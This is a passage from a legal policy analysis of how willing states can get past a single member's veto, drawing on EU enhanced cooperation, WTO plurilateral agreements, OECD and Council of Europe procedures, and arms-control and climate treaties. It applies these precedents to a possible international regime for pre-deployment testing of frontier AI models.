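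In *Spain and Italy v Council* (joined cases C-274/11 and C-295/11), the two governments asked the Court of Justice to annul the authorisation. They said its real aim was to shut them out of a difficult negotiation and take away their right to oppose the language rules. They also argued that enhanced cooperation was for cases where some members were not yet ready to act, whereas they had been willing to have a European patent in a different form.

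In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected Spain and Italy's claim that the Council had misused its powers. To prove misuse, they needed objective and consistent evidence that the Council had acted chiefly for an improper purpose or to evade a procedure the treaty prescribed. But the treaties do not exclude subjects that need unanimity from enhanced cooperation. Article 333 presupposes cooperation on such subjects, where unanimity requires only the participants' votes. The judges also refused to limit the procedure to cases where some members were not ready. States can use it when the Union cannot reach a goal because some states aren't interested, or because states that are all interested cannot agree on the content.

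Spain also complained that the Commission had allowed less than six months between proposing the language rules and proposing to go ahead without agreement on them. The judges accepted that not every failed negotiation meets the "last resort" condition, because otherwise members would stop looking for compromises that suit the whole Union. There must be no prospect of agreement in the foreseeable future. But the judges left that assessment mainly to the Council and checked only whether it had examined the facts carefully and impartially and given adequate reasons. The Council could cite ten years of negotiations and several failed language plans.

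The judges ruled that members of a core group may adopt rules an outsider would have voted against, but may not stop the outsider from using its powers and rights or meeting its obligations. As an outsider, Spain could keep its own patent law, and Spanish companies could apply for the new patent on the same terms as everyone else.

The ruling weakens unanimity as a bargaining tool. A government that holds out for better terms now risks the others settling without it, and if it joins later, it must accept the terms they agreed. Unanimity still protected Spain from having a patent system imposed on it, which was arguably the rule's purpose. But Spanish companies that do business in the other countries are subject to patents there in languages their government had objected to.

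Szwarc, in a critical note on the case, calls judicial control of enhanced cooperation "illusory to date". That fairly describes how the judges handled the last-resort condition, since the Council was deciding whether its own efforts had failed. Another case note, *Enhanced cooperation as a tool to…enhance integration* (2014), advises a state that dislikes one feature of a project to challenge the measures the group adopts rather than the decision to let the project start. Spain tried that too, and lost its second round of cases as well (EU Law Analysis, 2015). Italy joined the patent system later in 2015.

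### The loan to Ukraine and a second chance to block

The unitary patent needed little from the two states outside it. But a 2026 loan to Ukraine needed a vote from one of the states that had stayed out, which gave that state a second chance to block the loan.

In December 2025 the leaders of all 27 members agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, which the Union would borrow on the markets. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to pay. The conclusions of the European Council (2025) therefore provided for enhanced cooperation that would not affect the three states' financial obligations. In *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*, Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026) count this as only the fifth successful use of the procedure since the Treaty of Amsterdam.

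The Commission split the plan into three laws. One created the loan, and another let the money pass through an existing fund for Ukraine. The Council could adopt both by qualified majority. The third changed the Union's long-term budget so that it could guarantee the loan and pay the interest. Under the European Parliament's *Amending the multiannual financial framework for the years 2021 to 2027*, the guarantee could go above the budget's normal spending limits. All 27 members share that budget, and Article 312 TFEU requires all of them to approve changes to it. The rule that only participants vote did not apply, because this law was outside the enhanced cooperation.

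In late February 2026 the Council adopted the first two laws, but Hungary blocked the third over a dispute unrelated to the loan's terms. Deliveries of Russian oil through a pipeline across Ukraine had stopped, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán blamed the Ukrainian government. An earlier edition of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) briefing lists Slovakia as also blocking the law. The loan now existed in law, but the Union could not fund it as planned.

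The other governments were angry partly because Orbán had approved the plan in December and got his exemption in return. According to Euronews (2026), European Council President António Costa wrote to him that Hungary risked breaching the principle of sincere cooperation, which obliges members to help one another carry out the treaties. Article 327 also forbids states outside a group to impede its work. But probably neither rule could have overridden Hungary's veto, because Article 312 explicitly gives each member a vote on the budget and the December bargain was a political commitment. Ukraine also could not have waited for a ruling, since the judges had taken almost two years to decide the first patent case.

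Political events ended the deadlock. *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto* (Liboreiro, 2026) reports that Orbán lost an election in April and that Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's meetings, put the loan back on the agenda. Ukraine then announced that it had repaired the pipeline. On 23 April, two months after the veto, the Council adopted the last law without objection. *Council finalises €90 billion support loan to Ukraine* (EEAS, 2026) also records a vote that day by the 24 participants to release the first €45 billion.

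A group can avoid this problem by paying its own costs. Article 332 already makes participants bear the costs of enhanced cooperation, apart from the institutions' administrative expenses, unless all 27 members agree otherwise. The 24 could in principle have guaranteed the loan from their national budgets, though each would then have had to cover its own share. A testing laboratory would need far less money, and nine governments could probably fund it without affecting the Union's budget limits.

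### Nine members that want more testing than the AI Act requires

Suppose nine EU members want joint testing of frontier AI models that goes beyond the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI. The Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and the Commission enforces this, but companies do not need a government's approval before releasing a model. The nine might want to set up a joint laboratory for their testers, or to forbid the sale of a model until those testers have examined it. These two plans need different legal bases, and the voting rule changes again if the purpose is national security.

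| What the nine want | Likely legal basis | Vote needed to start | Can one outsider veto it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint research on testing | Research powers, Articles 179 to 190 TFEU | Qualified majority, and each participant's agreement | No |
| Approval before sale | Internal market, Article 114 TFEU | Qualified majority, after the Parliament's consent | No |
| A common EU security policy | Foreign and security policy, Article 329(2) TFEU | Unanimity of all 27 | Yes |
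| Tests for their own national security | Agreement outside the EU's institutions | None in the Council | No |

The laboratory is the easiest, because Article 184 TFEU allows research programmes in which only some members take part and pay. The nine may therefore not need enhanced cooperation. The AI Act does not prevent this, because Article 4(3) TFEU lets members keep their own research policies even when the Union has one. Methods for evaluating models are immature enough that much of the work would count as research. Routine checks on every new model might not count, and a research programme could not compel a developer to hand over a model.

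A rule that no model may go on sale before the joint tests would be much harder to adopt. Its natural legal basis is Article 114, on the internal market, which is also the main basis of the AI Act. Ordinarily, member states may legislate in this field only where the Union has not. The nine could answer that they would not be acting as separate states, because enhanced cooperation produces Union law. That meets the objection, but Article 326 still requires them to comply with existing Union law and forbids them to create barriers to trade between member states.

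The AI Act probably already regulates too much of this area for the nine states' rule to pass that test. Its purpose is to let AI products circulate throughout the Union on the same conditions, and according to its preamble, members may not restrict the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act authorises them to. The nine might point out that this passage mentions systems, while the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models behind them. Even so, a company that had met every requirement of the Act could lawfully sell a model in the other 18 states but not in theirs. The patent case is of limited help to them, because the unitary patent added a new right where the Union had no uniform one and took no product off the market.

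Willing states would do better to seek an amendment to the AI Act. It would need a qualified majority in the Council and the Parliament's approval, so no single state could veto it. They would have to try this first, because the Council can authorise enhanced cooperation only as a last resort, after a serious attempt to reach agreement among all 27 member states.

Calling the project a security matter could make the vote harder and would not necessarily free it from these limits. Under Article 24 TEU, the European Union's foreign and security policy covers "all questions relating to the Union's security". If the nine states wanted a common policy on the threat from foreign AI models, the Council would have to authorise them unanimously, so any of the other 18 could veto it. Article 24 also rules out legislative acts, so the policy could not impose a testing law on companies.

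Constructive abstention would not help the willing states either. Under Article 31, which the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) quotes in a comment on unanimity, a decision fails if the states that formally abstain make up at least a third of the members and at least a third of the population. If all 18 states outside the group abstained this way, they would make up two-thirds of the members and almost certainly more than a third of the population.

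The nine states cannot choose a legal basis just because it makes the vote easier, since the Court of Justice looks at a measure's aim and content. The lawyers who designed the Ukraine loan still had some discretion. They based the loan on Article 212 TFEU, which covers economic and financial help to other countries, even though they intended €60 billion of it for Ukraine's defence industry. According to Peters and colleagues, legal experts accepted that the foreign-policy rules did not apply. A law on the safety of AI products could likewise mention security without becoming foreign policy, if its main aim was to regulate the market.

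Article 4(2) TEU leaves each member state responsible for its own national security, and the AI Act does not affect that responsibility. The nine governments' security agencies could therefore agree to test models together for that purpose without a vote in the Council. They could test models that developers provide voluntarily or that are already on sale. But in *Privacy International* (2020), the Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain required telephone and internet companies to pass data to its intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. By the same reasoning, a law requiring AI developers to give the agencies unreleased models might still have to comply with EU law.

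## Consensus rules in the World Trade Organization and other bodies

Nine EU governments that cannot get the Council's authorisation can still test models together outside the Union's institutions. When only some members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) want a new agreement, they can also make it outside the organisation. This is their only option more often than it is for EU governments, because any one of the WTO's 166 members can keep a treaty out of the organisation.

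### Why a subgroup needs every member's agreement

The WTO's founding treaty, often called the Marrakesh Agreement, sorts the organisation's agreements into annexes. Those in Annexes 1 to 3 bind all members, while under Article II:3 the plurilateral agreements in Annex 4 bind only the members that accept them.

Under Article X:9, the parties to a trade agreement can ask the Ministerial Conference, a meeting of ministers from all WTO members, to add it to Annex 4. Between conferences, the General Council, made up of the members' representatives in Geneva, can decide instead. Either body can add an agreement only by consensus. The parties can also ask for their agreement to be removed from Annex 4. Article X:9 does not require consensus for removal, so the members could fall back on a majority vote.

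Giving outsiders a say over a treaty that won't bind them makes sense because a place in Annex 4 lets the group use resources that belong to all the members, such as the Secretariat's staff and budget. The listing can also give the group access to the WTO's dispute system. A state that wins a case can get permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply, sometimes under a different agreement from the one the loser broke.

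The group may also want to treat its own members better than outsiders, but the WTO's duty of equal treatment, called most-favoured-nation treatment, normally forbids this. A deal that violates this duty under the main agreements on goods or services needs authorisation by WTO-wide consensus, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *What is behind the e-commerce standoff at the WTO*. Regional trade agreements have their own exception.

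Hoekman and Sabel (2020) point out that several trade agreements that predate the WTO, on subjects from anti-dumping duties to product standards, bound only their signatories. Almost all of these became binding on every member when the WTO began in 1995. Annex 4 originally contained the four exceptions, on civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef. The dairy and beef agreements ended in 1997, and the members have never used Article X:9 to add a new one.

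### Three ways round the consensus rule

A group of WTO members can write new rules into their own schedules, the lists in which each member records its promises to open its markets to the others. About 70 members did this with rules on how governments license service providers, which they had finished negotiating in 2021. Jane Kelsey, an emeritus law professor at the University of Auckland and a critic of these agreements, says in *The backdoor strategy to adopt plurilateral agreements in the WTO* that most of them also signed a letter stating that this approach would not set a precedent. She adds that it works only for rules that fall entirely within the WTO's services agreement. Members outside the group can still cause delay by contesting a revised schedule, and India and South Africa held up some of these schedules until early 2024.

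A state could use its schedule to promise to decide within 60 days whether a foreign AI model has passed its tests. But the schedule is a poor place for the main duty in a testing agreement, because it records a state's obligations to foreign suppliers, not the checks it must impose on its own developers.

In a "critical mass" agreement, the participants extend the benefits to every WTO member, but the agreement takes effect only when they account for enough of the trade it covers. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, governments abolished tariffs on computers, chips and similar goods from all WTO members once the participants accounted for about 90% of world trade in them. They could tolerate free riders because non-participants had only a small share of that trade. A testing agreement that required the participation of states hosting 90% of frontier AI development would need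 the United States and probably China, so each could block it by staying out.

The remaining option is to make a treaty outside the WTO, which needs nobody's permission but leaves the parties' WTO duties in place. Some groups have hoped to bring such a treaty into the WTO later. Kelsey gives the example of a services agreement that a group of members negotiated between 2013 and 2016 but never finished, so they never had to work out how to bring it in without consensus.

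### The investment agreement

The Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement is meant to help countries attract foreign investment by making their rules and procedures clearer and simpler. An Indian research paper, *Investment Facilitation for Development at WTO*, acknowledges that the agreement avoids the most contentious subjects, such as market access and lawsuits by investors against governments. The paper argues that the agreement's procedural rules still turn domestic regulatory practice into new binding commitments.

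A group of WTO members launched the investment facilitation initiative in 2017, with China as a leading supporter. By March 2026 it had 129 participants, more than three-quarters of WTO members. Over about two years, the participants made a dozen formal requests to add the agreement to Annex 4, according to *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. India, South Africa and Türkiye blocked the requests.

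South Africa dropped its objection in December 2025, and Türkiye did the same on 26 March 2026, at the opening of the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, as *Are We One Step Away from a Ministerial Decision* (2026) recounts. The United States had not joined the agreement, but WTTL's *India Still Rejects IFDA as WTO Rule* reports that Washington chose not to object to others placing the agreement in Annex 4. India, the only remaining objector, refused to let it through. Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, and Cameroon, the host, had pleaded with India to do so because the agreement might bring investment to Africa, according to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group critical of plurilateral agreements.

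India has several legal objections. An Indian paper, reported by Kanth (2025) in *Trade*, cites the mandate of the Doha Round, the trade negotiations that began in 2001. WTO members agreed in 2004 to drop investment from that round, and India says the WTO has received no mandate to negotiate on it since. India also says investment is not a core trade issue, which matters because Article X:9 covers only "a trade agreement". The participants can answer the first objection by noting that Article X:9 requires consensus to add an agreement but does not say who must approve the negotiations beforehand. The second is harder to dismiss, though rules that help companies set up abroad are surely closer to trade than AI safety tests are.

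India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, called consensus the bedrock of the WTO's legitimacy and defended each member's right not to bind itself to rules it doesn't accept, according to the Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO’s Geneva meeting*. But the investment agreement would not bind India, so that right does not justify India stopping 129 other members from going ahead with it.

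India's better argument is that if such agreements multiply, they will take up the organisation's staff time and money and let members with large delegations choose the subjects, while older promises to developing countries remain unmet. The Lowy Institute's *What is India’s game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may also be using the block as leverage in other disputes. Consensus allows this because a member can block an agreement without showing that it would be harmed.

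In July 2026, during a regular review of India's trade policy, Gambia and Costa Rica asked India to withdraw its opposition to the investment agreement, according to The Indian Express' *India & most WTO members remain at loggerheads on plurilateral pacts*. In September India proposed a common understanding on safeguards for plurilateral agreements, so that they would neither harm members that stay out nor divert the WTO's budget. The Indian Express' *India sets terms to advance talks on WTO plurilateral deal* (2026) calls this a softening, but Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) leaves open whether India's resistance is weakening.

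The African, Caribbean and Pacific group shares India's general dislike of these agreements, although two-thirds of its members are in the investment agreement, as Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out. As of October 2026, the investment agreement had still not been added to Annex 4.

### The E-Commerce Agreement

The supporters of the E-Commerce Agreement met the same obstacle and decided to start without consensus. Their agreement sets common rules on matters such as electronic signatures, contracts and invoices, and forbids customs duties on electronic transmissions. They finished the text in July 2024. In February 2025 and again that December, the General Council failed to reach consensus on adding it to Annex 4.

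On 28 March 2026, in Yaoundé, 66 WTO members agreed to bring baseline digital trade rules into force among themselves. They included China, Japan, the United Kingdom and the EU's 27 states, but not the United States or India. According to DFAT (2026), Australia's foreign ministry, they cover about 70% of global trade. In Reuters' *WTO members bypass opposition to introduce world's first baseline digital trade rules*, a European diplomat said the message to countries using consensus to block progress was "we will proceed anyway".

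The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the full text, including an interim annex. The participants could not use the WTO's dispute system, so they copied its rules into the annex and replaced the WTO's dispute body with a committee of the parties. If a party appeals, three arbitrators decide the case, normally within 90 days. The participants will keep asking the WTO to add the agreement to Annex 4. The interim annex will lapse on the day it is added, except for rules on unfinished disputes.

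The agreement is open to any WTO member, and members that don't join may attend the committee as observers. It enters into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, so the EU and 18 others would be enough. Trade β Blog counted 67 participants in July 2026. Even if all 40 outside the EU ratified, they would be five short. The participants have avoided India's veto, but the EU can now keep the agreement from entering into force unless more members join.

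### Does the interim arrangement break WTO law?

The participants did not need the WTO's permission to make a treaty with one another. Marceau and Comont, in *The New Way of Working at the WTO*, describe the agreement as an autonomous treaty under public international law. They call it an "imperfect agreement" because it binds its parties and stays connected to the WTO but operates outside the organisation's formal legal structure. Under Article 3, it creates no rights or obligations for WTO members that have not accepted it, and it does not reduce the parties' obligations under WTO law.

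The dispute is mostly over the agreement's connection to the WTO. The agreement names the WTO's Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, as depositary, the official who keeps the treaty and receives the ratifications, and requires the WTO Secretariat to service the agreement. Okonjo-Iweala accepted the role and sent out certified copies on 10 June 2026.

Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, a report hostile to the arrangement, quotes the Secretariat's defence of it. The Secretariat relied on customary international law, including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, and on practice in the United Nations system. It also argued that nothing in the WTO agreement prevents the Director-General from serving as depositary for other treaties.

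Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same silence. Article XIV of the Marrakesh Agreement makes the Director-General depositary for that agreement and those annexed to it, and Article II:3 defines plurilateral trade agreements as those in Annex 4. Mohamadieh (2026), in *The unravelling of the WTO’s institutional sanctity?*, concludes that the Director-General's mandate as depositary covers only these agreements. She adds that the Director-General may have breached Article VI:4, which requires WTO officials to avoid any action that might reflect badly on their position as international officials.

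Kelsey accuses the participants of breaching that article too, because it forbids members to influence officials in their duties. She also warns that if a winning party wanted to retaliate under other WTO agreements, WTO bodies would have to deal with a dispute under a non-WTO treaty. More broadly, she worries that members will stop seeking consensus if they can get the organisation's services without it.

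The critics are probably right about the officials. An international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, expressly or by implication. Article 76 of the Vienna Convention allows an organisation's chief officer to be a depositary, but it does not settle whether the organisation's own rules permit this. Still, keeping a treaty and counting ratifications is clerical work that does little harm. Servicing the agreement for years is more serious, because India and others would be helping to pay for something they had refused to approve.

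Even if the critics are right about all of this, the participants' treaty would survive. Mohamadieh herself notes that the participants could have chosen one or more states as depositary, so they could fix the fault by changing a few clauses.

WTO members argued at length about the status of the e-commerce agreement in the General Council in July 2026. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected to the use of the WTO's institutions without asking the members, but not to the substance of the agreement. Some governments that usually support plurilateral agreements shared the concern. The Director-General defended her decision but urged the participants to sort out their position with the other members.

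According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), the United States argued at the October meeting that she had no authority to act as depositary while members were blocking the agreement's inclusion in the WTO, and the EU disagreed. The American government does not object to small groups as such. Kelsey reports that before the Yaoundé conference its trade representative had proposed "interim plurilaterals" that would not need full consensus, and the United States has since joined a separate group that promises not to tax electronic transmissions.

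The coordinators want the 45 acceptances by mid-2027, a target one of them called ambitious but feasible, so they did not expect the agreement to take effect by December 2026. By October the members still disagreed about the Director-General's role.

### A testing agreement in the WTO

States that wanted to add a treaty on pre-deployment testing to Annex 4 would have a harder task than either of these groups. They would first have to show that it was a trade agreement. A promise to accept one another's test results might qualify, since it would save developers from repeating tests in every market. A duty to test whether models can help people make biological weapons would be much harder to describe that way. Even if the treaty qualified, any member could block it, perhaps to win a concession on fisheries or farm subsidies.

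The e-commerce group's method is more useful than Annex 4 to states that want an agreement on frontier AI testing. They could make a free-standing treaty, copy whatever dispute rules they liked, and keep it open to latecomers. But they should choose a willing government as depositary and pay for their own secretariat, because using the WTO's offices would give opponents a new legal complaint. The e-commerce group had reason to stay close to the WTO because it wants its agreement added to the WTO rulebook eventually, but that reason doesn't apply to a testing group.

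### ASEAN, the OECD and the Council of Europe

Other organisations have tried to let some members go ahead without the rest, and their texts differ a lot in how much power the other members keep.

| Where the group wants to act | Who authorises it | Vote needed | Can one outsider block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, Annex 4 | Ministerial Conference or General Council | Consensus, with no vote if it fails | Yes |
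| ASEAN, flexible participation | The member states | Consensus | Yes |
| OECD, decision or recommendation | OECD Council | Agreement of all members that do not abstain | Yes, by voting no |
| Council of Europe, partial agreement | Committee of Ministers | Two-thirds of votes cast, and a majority of all members | No |
| Treaty outside any organisation | Nobody | None | No |

Article 21(2) of the 2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) allows "flexible participation" in carrying out economic commitments. Under one such formula, ASEAN Minus X, some of the eleven members start and the others follow when they are ready. Members may use the formula only "where there is a consensus to do so". Even a government that wants to stay out must therefore agree to let the others begin, so the formula helps when a member is willing but slow, not when it is opposed. If consensus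 fails, Article 20 allows the leaders to choose another way to decide, but the Charter does not require them to.

If Singapore and four neighbours wanted a joint testing programme inside ASEAN, they would have to present it as an economic commitment and then persuade all the other members.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly rich members, lets a member stay out of a decision without blocking it. Article 6 of its founding convention (1960) requires all members to agree to a decision or recommendation, but if a member abstains, the measure still passes and applies to the others. The OECD Council created the International Energy Agency this way in 1974, when Finland, France and Greece abstained.

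An OECD member that abstains from a decision is not bound by it, which is the freedom Goyal asked for at the WTO. But a member that votes no can still block the decision for everyone, so the rule works only if governments that dislike a project are willing to abstain and let the others go ahead.

Under a binding OECD decision of 1981, members accept safety data on chemicals from one another's laboratories if the laboratories used agreed methods. A similar decision for frontier AI models would spare companies from repeating the same tests in a dozen countries. The United States, as a member, could veto the decision, or abstain and leave the other 37 members to apply it. China is not a member and has no vote. If adopted, the decision would bind each participating state only after that state had completed its own constitutional procedures.

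The Council of Europe has the easiest rule for a group of states that wants to proceed despite determined opposition. It allows partial agreements, which are activities that only some of its 46 members join and fund. Under a 1993 resolution, the Committee of Ministers can authorise a partial agreement by two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that a majority of all members (at least 24) vote in favour. The states that want to take part then adopt the agreement's rules among themselves.

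In the Council of Europe, as under the EU's enhanced cooperation in most fields, ten willing governments would still need votes from others that do not plan to join, but no single government could stop them. In 2023 the organisation used this procedure to set up a register of the damage Russia has caused in Ukraine. Hungary, Serbia and Türkiye stayed out, while three non-members, Canada, Japan and the United States, joined. The organisation calls arrangements open to non-members "enlarged partial agreements".

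Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway could use an enlarged partial agreement of the Council of Europe to run a joint testing centre and invite Canada and Japan to join. The agreement would give them staff and a legal framework without waiting for the Council's AI convention to enter into force. They would have to exclude military work, because the Council's Statute excludes national defence.

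A centre of this kind could not by itself require developers to submit their models. The participants would need national laws or a treaty to do that, and the organisation has combined the two before. In 1964, eight governments working under a partial agreement concluded a convention on common quality standards for medicines, the European Pharmacopoeia, and promised to make the standards official in their own countries. Most of Europe has since joined. The original eight could inspect medicines on sale in their own pharmacies, but a European testing centre would depend on American or Chinese companies to hand over models before release.

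## Blocked negotiations and entry-into-force conditions

If a text is blocked in one body, governments can sometimes adopt it in another, or restart negotiations in one with a different voting rule. Arms-control negotiators have done both, and the chair of one climate conference overruled the objector. Even after adoption, the treaty may still need the objector's ratification to enter into force.

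### The test-ban treaty moves to the General Assembly

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that then had 61 members and worked by consensus. In January 1996 the draft still had 1,200 brackets around disputed wording, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. By August the chairman of the talks had a clean text that most members could accept, but India blocked it, complaining that the treaty set no deadline for the nuclear powers to disarm and could not enter into force unless India ratified it. The Conference also could not agree to send its committee's report to New York, and Egypt's delegation expressed regret about this in the UN General Assembly.

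Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly instead. According to *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), Australia asked the Assembly on 22 August to resume work on the subject, as an earlier resolution allowed, and submitted a draft identical to the one from Geneva. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty*, 1996). Bhutan, India and Libya voted against.

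Leaving the text unchanged probably helped, because any amendment would have led to more. India could no longer stop the text from becoming a treaty, but it could still refuse to sign.

### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty sets rules for international sales of conventional weapons. In 2009 the United States agreed to support negotiations only if they ran by consensus. That condition was meant to protect American interests, but it also gave every other government a veto. A conference in July 2012 ended without a treaty after the United States asked for more time. At a second conference, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text on 28 March 2013.

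Supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later, on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three governments voted no, while China, India and Russia abstained. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states and entered into force on 24 December 2014. China joined in 2020, so a large state may later accept a treaty it did not support at first.

### The landmine ban

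Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines moved to a new forum before they had a treaty text. In May 1996, a UN conference working by consensus tightened the rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

The governments that took up the offer negotiated outside the UN, and only states that had endorsed the aim of a ban could participate fully. At the final conference, in Oslo in September 1997, the rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for Korea and a delay before some duties took effect, but it could not block the text and withdrew its proposals after failing to win enough support. The conference adopted the treaty without a vote on 18 September, and 122 states signed it in December. The treaty entered into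 force on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications.

China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, and their absence eventually weakened it. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Still, each party could destroy its own mines without help from the non-participants, whereas states that want to test other countries' unreleased AI models need those countries' cooperation.

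### Overruling Bolivia in Cancún

At the UN climate conference in Cancún, Mexico, the chair kept the negotiations in the same forum and overruled the only objector. The parties to the UN climate convention have never agreed on a general voting rule, so they take most decisions by consensus. On 11 December 2010, Bolivia objected to a package of decisions on emissions and climate finance because it considered them too weak. The chair, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus did not give one country a veto. She noted Bolivia's objection and declared the decisions adopted, without a vote.

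Bolivia had a good legal case because it had formally objected. But the climate convention does not define consensus, and almost every other government wanted the package, so the chair declared consensus anyway. A chair in the World Trade Organization could not declare consensus over a formal objection, because the organization's founding treaty defines the term.

Overruling a powerful state is riskier. In Doha in December 2012, the chair of the UN climate conference adopted a package over Russia's protests. In June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine held up one of the climate convention's working bodies for its whole two-week session in a dispute over how decisions are made. When Mexico suggested adopting the Arms Trade Treaty over the three objections in March 2013, Russia protested and the conference's president did not try it. Cancún is therefore a weak precedent for adopting a testing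 treaty over the objections of the United States or China.

### How the test-ban treaty gave India its veto back

The text that Australia took to New York included Article XIV, which India had objected to. Under this article, the treaty enters into force only after ratification by 44 named states, those that took part in the Conference's work in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a clause that covered India because they did not want to give up testing while India could still develop its weapons. India had tried to stay off the list by refusing to host stations for the treaty's monitoring network, but the drafters included India anyway.

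The General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September despite India's opposition, but it could not make India ratify. By 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. India, North Korea and Pakistan had never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. The treaty is still not in force 30 years after it opened for signature.

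Such a list also lets states wait for one another. Pakistan has said it will not be the first in its region to sign, and China has little reason to ratify before the United States does. Article XIV lets the ratifying states hold conferences on how to speed up ratification, but these conferences cannot drop a state from the list.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been of some use to its signatories even though it is not in force. A preparatory commission runs most of the planned monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. An AI testing treaty with a similar entry-into-force clause could likewise let its signatories develop shared methods while they waited, but developers would have no duty to submit models until it took effect.

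### Kyoto and Russia's decisive share

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. It could enter into force only after 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

Under a 55% threshold, a state can block a treaty by itself only if its share is above 45%, because otherwise the rest can reach 55% without it. The United States had the largest share, 36.1%, so no state had a veto at the start. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, the share that other states could withhold without blocking it fell to 8.9% (45 minus 36.1). Russia had 17.4%, so the protocol could not enter into force without it. Japan's share, 8.5%, was slightly too small to give it the same power.

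Russia benefited from its position. Later in 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004, the European Union agreed to terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its work on ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

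The Paris Agreement of 2015 used a similar clause without this trouble. To enter into force, it needed 55 parties that together accounted for 55% of global emissions. China had about 20% and the United States about 18%, so even together they could not have blocked it. Both joined in September 2016, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Time from opening for signature to entry into force |
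|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Any 40 states | 15 months |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Any 50 states | Almost 19 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and any 40 others | 20 months |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of global emissions | Under 7 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of their group's 1990 emissions | Almost 7 years |
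| Test-ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

A treaty can succeed even if particular states must ratify it before it takes effect, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did. The three states it named had led the negotiations and wanted the treaty. China and France, also nuclear powers, weren't on the list and joined only in 1992. If their ratification had also been required, the treaty might have taken more than two decades to enter into force. Some treaties instead require ratification by a minimum number of states from a category. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, requires at least three of the Council's member states to ratify.

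Six treaties are too few to show how much the entry-into-force clause itself matters. The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly because the largest emitters wanted it, and they might have ratified it just as fast under any clause.

### A testing treaty under three clauses

Drafters of a treaty on pre-deployment testing could count AI computing power the way the Kyoto drafters counted emissions. *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI, has the latest published shares. It estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

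The drafters consider three clauses for the treaty's entry into force. The first requires ratification by any ten states. The second requires ratification by ten states that together have at least 55% of the computing power. The third requires ratification by ten named states, for example Britain, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States. The table assumes that more than ten states want the treaty.

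| Clause | Can the United States block it alone? | Can China block it alone? | Can any other state block it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ten ratifications | No | No | No |
| Ten ratifications with 55% of computing power | Yes, the rest have only 28% | No, the rest have 90% | No |
| Ten named states | Yes | Yes | Yes, each of the other eight |

The easiest condition to meet would be ratification by any ten states. If the 21 countries whose leaders have called for mandatory testing negotiated a treaty, 11 of them could fail to ratify and it would still enter into force. No single state could hold up the treaty to win concessions, as Russia did. But the ten might include neither the United States nor China, and they would then take on the cost of testing without any assurance that they would see an unreleased model. Some governments might refuse to ratify on those terms.

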